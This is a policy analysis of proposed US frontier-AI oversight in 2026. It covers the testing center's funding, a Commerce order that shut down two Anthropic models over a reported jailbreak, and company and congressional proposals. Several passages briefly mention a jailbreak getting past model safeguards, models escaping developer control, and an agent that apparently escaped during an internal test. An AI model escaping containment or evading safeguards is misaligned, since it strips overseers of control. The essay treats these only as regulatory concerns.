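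The pause therefore seems to have mainly affected reports about American models. In 2024 the center published the results of tests it ran with the British on American models before their release. Such reports are the most likely to help an American developer's customers decide whether to trust its product. The remaining reports are still commercially useful to American developers, because buyers learn from them that Chinese competitors are behind and sometimes that their safeguards are weak. Developers that wanted this kind of publicity lost little in June, but those that wanted independent evidence about their own safety lost most of what the center could offer.

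Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on June 26 in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the center a trusted resource for leading AI companies and asked that it be free to publish where possible. He argued that the center and the NSA could work together, and didn't want the NSA excluded.

### A bill for $20 million a year

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 for a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much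 the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

Transformer gives a more practical reason for the lower figure. A House rule kept the bill from authorizing more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. That would explain why a sponsor who thought his own bill inadequate didn't force a vote. Republicans and Democrats on the committee supported a larger sum, and in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit testing experts who could earn much more at private companies.

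Under the bill, a president could no longer close the center by order, and permanence might make hiring easier. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and it could keep giving $10 million. Even if it granted the full $20 million, the center would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

In July the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full House. Senators had reintroduced a similar bill in February. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

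### Eighteen days in June

The government can still control developers even though the center is weak. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safeguards.

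Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. Five Democratic senators reconstructed the events in an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) called the action against Anthropic unprecedented.

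American AI developers face this fallback in its harshest form. If no established body decides whether a model is safe enough, senior officials can still decide in an afternoon, under a law written for another purpose and with no published standard. The officials may have had a sound reason in June, but a company can't prepare for a test without knowing what it is.

The cost of such a decision gives a developer some reason to accept a slower but more predictable process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings in $10 million a day. An 18-day shutdown costs $180 million in sales, and a review that delays the release by two days costs $20 million. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than

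$20 million ÷ $180 million ≈ 11 percentage points

If the review took two weeks, the reduction would have to be about 78 points, which is possible only if a shutdown was already very likely. Developers should therefore want reviews that are quick as well as predictable. The real thresholds are lower, because a sudden shutdown also drives customers away. The senators warned that businesses would avoid using American models for important work if they could lose access without notice, and that some would turn to Chinese models instead.

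The calculation depends on the rest of the government respecting the review's result, which it apparently didn't do in June. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with the company, but the center's work seems to have had little influence on the decision. Officials and business leaders close to the president had the influence that mattered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access.

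The EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, which federal judges had to respect, gave utilities much stronger protection than AI developers get from the testing center. The center's examination of a model does not prevent any official from acting against it. Giving the center $100 million would improve its tests but would not change this. A developer that wanted protection from a repeat of what happened in June would have to ask Congress for a law that establishes whose judgment counts.

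### Closer to the White House

The center could also gain influence by moving closer to decision-makers. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

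Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought the change could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The events of June support them, since good technical work had counted for little when the center was far from the decision. Britain offers some support too, since the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer says the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. In June, OpenAI had asked that the center's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official.

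Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the White House or the technology industry. The British comparison is less reassuring here, because Britain's institute has a much larger staff of its own and developers cite its findings publicly. The American center would send senior people away while it had no permanent director and could not publish freely.

A developer might welcome the move because it could give the company a contact who understands the model and can reach the president. But a technical body appealed to developers mainly because its judgments would be separate from sudden political decisions, and they would be less separate if its senior staff worked for the people who make those decisions. That would probably bother Anthropic, since one director apparently lost his job just because he had worked there, but a company on good terms with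 the administration might not mind.

### Did the restrictions change what developers wanted?

Seven AI developers asked Congress to make the center permanent in October 2024, when the administration that had created it was still in power and wanted to keep it. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. These dates don't support the conclusion that the June restrictions taught developers to value a predictable overseer.

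OpenAI could still have been worried about arbitrary decisions. In early May, Axios described reports that the White House was considering whether to require clearance of new models before release. The executive order that gave the NSA a leading role came out on the same day as OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI praised the order, but SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that it wanted the center's civilian scientists in charge instead of the NSA. This is the best evidence for the fallback motive, because OpenAI was comparing two specific overseers and chose the more open one. But OpenAI also wrote that the center should not approve or block releases, which is consistent with simply wanting a regulator that lacks that power.

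OpenAI has since repeated its request in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but its position is much the same as in the blueprint. A change of position would be easier to see in a company that had previously kept its distance. xAI is the obvious candidate, because it signed neither letter in 2024 but agreed to testing in May 2026. However, it agreed before the June restrictions and only one day after the reports about clearance, too soon for those reports to have prompted the decision.

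The senators made the strongest case for predictable rules in their letter, but they were describing what they thought companies and customers needed. Anthropic had the most direct reason to want a different process after June. It had already signed the October 2024 letter, so a new request for a stronger center would not by itself show that the shutdown had changed its mind. A request for something it had not wanted before, such as a binding standard for officials to follow when they restrict a model, would be stronger evidence.

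## What AI developers' proposals would give the overseer, and what they would withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic have each drafted rules for their own overseer. OpenAI published a blueprint on June 2, 2026, and Politico published a confidential Anthropic bill on October 16. OpenAI's plan would give the government a lot of information about new models but no power to stop one. Anthropic's would let the government stop a model, but only if it won a difficult court case. Both are specific enough to compare with what each motive would lead a company to ask for.

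### OpenAI's blueprint, clause by clause

OpenAI's blueprint would replace the testing center's voluntary program with a required evaluation of the most capable models before public release. This would slow down OpenAI's own products, which is consistent with a safety motive and counts against the idea that OpenAI only wants speed. It is also consistent with wanting public trust, because customers learn more from a test that no developer can skip. But OpenAI already submits models voluntarily, so it would lose less from the requirement than a competitor that doesn't. The requirement would also begin only when the center had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint gives no date or measure for that.

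The center could recommend changes to a model but not approve or block it. This is strong evidence against the public-trust motive, because a company with that motive should want an overseer that can block a model. The blueprint partly makes up for this by requiring developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded, so a hospital could decide not to buy a model that did badly. OpenAI also wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their safety obligations, but it doesn't explain what should happen if a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to release.

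In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this gap would matter in an emergency. He expects security officials to act on sufficiently alarming results whether or not the law authorized them to. He also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the way to keep testing from turning into a licensing system is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly in the open. That gives OpenAI another reason to prefer the center to the National Security Agency.

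OpenAI wants the law to set a time limit for each evaluation. If the center missed the limit because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The clause serves developers' interest in speed, but it would also give them less reason to defend the center. Aircraft makers lobbied to reopen the FAA's registry because they couldn't deliver planes without it, while a developer with this clause could keep releasing models even if the center closed for a month.

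Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each submit a model every eight weeks and the center can finish testing one every four weeks. Developers would then legally release two-thirds of their models without a finished evaluation. Under the FDA's rules, the same shortage would keep products waiting, and their makers would write to Congress about the delay. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund the center properly and let it hire quickly, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wants the center understaffed.

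Once the federal system exists, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, as the shield motive predicts. The request is milder than it could be, because OpenAI would base the federal rules on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Mowshowitz thinks such a deal could be worth accepting if the details were good. But he worries that the fines would be too small, that federal officials would enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never revisit the subject after preempting state laws.

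OpenAI asks for less protection from lawsuits than a company that mainly feared them would. The blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms, whereas mortgage lenders went to the Supreme Court to defend theirs. The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor, and a good evaluation could still help a developer persuade a jury that it had been careful. Even so, a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had little reason to volunteer its opposition.

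The blueprint would also forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation. The ban could keep out competitors that avoid testing, so it fits the entry motive as well as the public trust motive. It also counts against the idea that OpenAI wants testing to have no practical effect. A developer would need a finished evaluation to sell to the government, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate. If the evaluation were late, the developer could sell to the public but not to federal agencies, so it would have a reason to defend the center's staff after all.

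The remaining duties include yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and better security for unreleased models. All of them burden OpenAI, as we would expect if it were motivated by safety. But they are weaker evidence of that motive than they seem, because OpenAI drew many of them from state laws that frontier developers already have to follow or soon will.

### Anthropic's bill and the June shutdown

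Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to repeat the June order that led the company to shut off two of its models. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

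A company that had been through the events of June would want exactly this, and it is better evidence of the fallback motive than another letter praising the testing center. The timing is less clear, because Anthropic may have settled on some of the bill's proposals before the order arrived on June 12. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the bill contains proposals that the company had been promoting since June.

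Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He is right about the wording, although the department couldn't get an order without proving a risk of more than $1 billion or 50 casualties. The larger difficulty is that the department would have to prove this before any harm had occurred, about a model the developer understands far better than the government does.

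The draft relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. OpenAI's blueprint is stricter here, because the center would certify the assessors.

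The public-trust motive therefore explains little of Anthropic's draft. Buyers have no reason to rely on an evaluator that certifies itself, and under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The safety motive explains somewhat more. Hashim credits the draft with stronger provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress, and with ways to handle the automation of AI research and models that escape containment. Those provisions would bind Anthropic too.

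The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

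If the revision gives up much of the preemption but keeps the court requirement, Anthropic probably fears sudden federal orders more than state laws.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord gives no public body the power to refuse anything.

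Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74% of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted safety guardrails. A promise by those leaders to supervise themselves is unlikely to reassure people who distrust them.

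Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute.

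The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since added a timetable to the accord, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force. OpenAI had proposed in June that a civilian technical center take the lead, so it signed up to something quite different.

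The signatures are poor evidence of what the companies want. After the June order against Anthropic, a company might well sign a voluntary document rather than risk the consequences of refusing. Open Magazine adds that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. How much the companies let their auditors see and publish will be better evidence. A company could hire an auditor by December 31 just for appearances and give it little to look at. If it wants real scrutiny, it can let the auditor see unreleased models and publish unwelcome findings.

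### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger oversight than either company. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

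| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a release | State frontier-safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The testing center, plus assessors it certifies | Nobody new | Preempted |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Partly preempted |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organizations | The government | Stronger ones survive |
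| MONITOR | Independent organizations | The government, whose approval every advanced model would need | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger ones survive |

The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE AI, models would have to meet government standards before a company could use them internally or release them. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

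Proposals have quickly moved away from preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the plan that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. If OpenAI or Anthropic supports one of them anyway, that will be evidence against the view that the companies mainly want protection from state regulation.

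MONITOR would change the developers' motives more than the other two. No American law now requires a developer to get approval before selling a model. If Congress passed Schiff's bill, developers would be in the same position as aircraft makers, and would probably start lobbying for more reviewers and firm deadlines. Schiff has written that he is "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), but they might respond differently to a bill that lets the government refuse them approval.

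SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary the power to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, a developer could face a halt order without most of the system that should make such orders predictable. The delay is also long for anyone worried about the models being built now.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law, and FRONTIER and MONITOR will expire with the current Congress in January. SAFE AI is the only one with a Republican backer.

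### Would the rules keep competitors out?

Some people in the industry and the government suspect that the leading developers want regulation because it would hurt smaller ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture in October 2023. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and of damaging startups. LeCun's charge could be right even though Meta had an interest of its own, since it was giving away the weights of its models, the files needed to run or modify them.

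Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that startups are among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption covers the law's heaviest duties, but a smaller company that trains a model with enough computing power still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. OpenAI's blueprint likewise limits mandatory testing to the most capable systems and warns against "locking today's industry structure into law".

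The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act made a similar case. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin said the bill recognized that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

Support for exemptions is evidence that an AI developer isn't trying to keep out new competitors, though weaker evidence than it would be in trucking. A startup that builds a medical app on Claude is Anthropic's customer, so exempting it doesn't hurt Anthropic and probably brings in business. The competitors Anthropic would gain from excluding are the few companies close to the frontier, and the rules would cover them.

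A threshold also creates a problem for a company that is about to cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits and testing cost $20 million a year:

$20 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.1%, but $20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%

The expense would be negligible for the giant, but a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would have to spend 4% of it, while one slightly below the line would pay nothing. Trebbi and Zhang found that compliance takes the largest share of wages at medium-sized firms, and such AI rules could easily have the same effect. Congress could soften it by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, or by having the government pay for a company's first evaluation.

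An evaluation before release matters more, and a mistaken refusal does more harm, for open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights as Meta did. They can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it if a later test goes badly. OpenAI's clause on late testing is also much riskier for open-weight models, since the center's findings might arrive when nobody could act on them. And anyone can modify published weights, so lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible for testing the new version.

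The ban on government use could shut out some safe open-weight models, because a small or foreign developer may never ask for an evaluation. The center, which has already assessed Chinese models, could easily fix this by evaluating published models without waiting for a request and letting agencies use the results. If OpenAI opposed that, it would look much more likely that the company wants to keep competitors out.

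SAFE AI's limits on growth in capabilities could protect the leaders in another way. If every company faces the same maximum rate of improvement, the leader stays ahead. A limit on the level of capability would slow the leaders while letting others catch up. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Anthropic's draft proposes a limit on growth, so this protection would be a side effect of a safety measure rather than something the leaders had lobbied for.

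### What the older overseers suggest

AI developers could pay fees to fund the center's evaluators, much as drug companies pay fees to the FDA. Congress could make the fees conditional on continued public funding, as it did for the FDA. Suppose Congress gives the center $10 million and six developers share $90 million in fees. If a small cut in the appropriation stopped all the fees, the center would lose nearly all its money. It would be safer to reduce the fees in proportion to the cut, so that losing $1 million in public funding would also cost the center $9 million in fees.

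The FDA collects fees from many more companies, though. In this example each developer would supply 15% of the center's budget, so the center could hardly ignore a developer's threat to leave the program. The fee should therefore be compulsory, and its amount shouldn't depend on whether a company likes the results.

If the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer could release its model once the deadline passed, even if the center hadn't finished. A compromise would let the developer release the model to a limited group of customers when time runs out, and to everyone after a further fixed period. The time should start only once the center has everything it needs, as it does after the FDA's 60-day check. Otherwise, a developer could gain by handing over the model late. Unlike the FDA, a center that can't approve or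 block anything has no decision to rush as a deadline approaches, but it might still skip the longest tests.

When companies or their contractors do the testing, an AI law should avoid the problems in Boeing's case. Unlike the 2018 aviation law, it should let the center repeat any outside evaluation without first proving that safety requires it, and should let the center reject an evaluator. It should also make developers report changes made after the test, so that a late change like Boeing's to MCAS would be reviewed. A developer can alter a model's behavior in an afternoon, so a rule about which new versions need another evaluation may matter as much as the first evaluation.

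The Chemical Safety Board is a model for investigating AI incidents. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to report serious incidents but doesn't propose a body to investigate them. A small board could subpoena records, find out why safeguards failed and publish the lessons for every developer. Congress could also keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits, as it did for chemical accidents. The board should cost little, and the leading developers might well support it for the same reasons that chemical companies support the Chemical Safety Board.

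Such a board would need a broader definition of an incident than OpenAI's. The blueprint's reporting rule covers "deployed models", but the advocacy groups had complained in September that companies weren't fully open about losing control of unreleased models. ExxonMobil fought the Chemical Safety Board over records about a near miss at its refinery in Torrance, and AI developers could similarly resist sharing records about an agent that escaped during an internal test and did no damage. Other developers could learn from such incidents with the least harm done.

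### Where the comparison fails

These older systems depend on knowledge that AI testers don't yet have. The FAA checks an aircraft against written rules that engineers have developed over a century, and the FDA compares patients who took a drug with those who didn't. AI testers can measure whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but they have no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI asks the center to develop ways of measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development, because policymakers lack reliable ones. Until such standards exist, officials with a power to refuse would have to rely largely on their own judgment, and developers have some reason to fear that. The lack of standards is also a good reason not to freeze the rules, as Anthropic's draft would.

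AI developers also don't need a regulator's approval to sell their products. The need for approval was much of the reason aircraft makers supported the FAA and drug companies were willing to pay for reviewers. Because AI developers don't have that need, Congress shouldn't expect them to lobby as hard for the center's staff, even if they write that the center is important.

A bad used car in Akerlof's market hurts its buyer, but an AI model may harm people who never bought it. A bank that buys a model wants to know whether it will handle the bank's accounts correctly, but has much less reason to pay extra for proof that a stranger can't use the same model to design a weapon. The need for public trust could therefore lead developers to want good tests of reliability, yet give them little commercial reason to want good tests for catastrophic risks. SAFE AI's liability rule is meant to address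 this gap by making developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Developers would then have a financial reason to look for those dangers before release, even if no customer asked.
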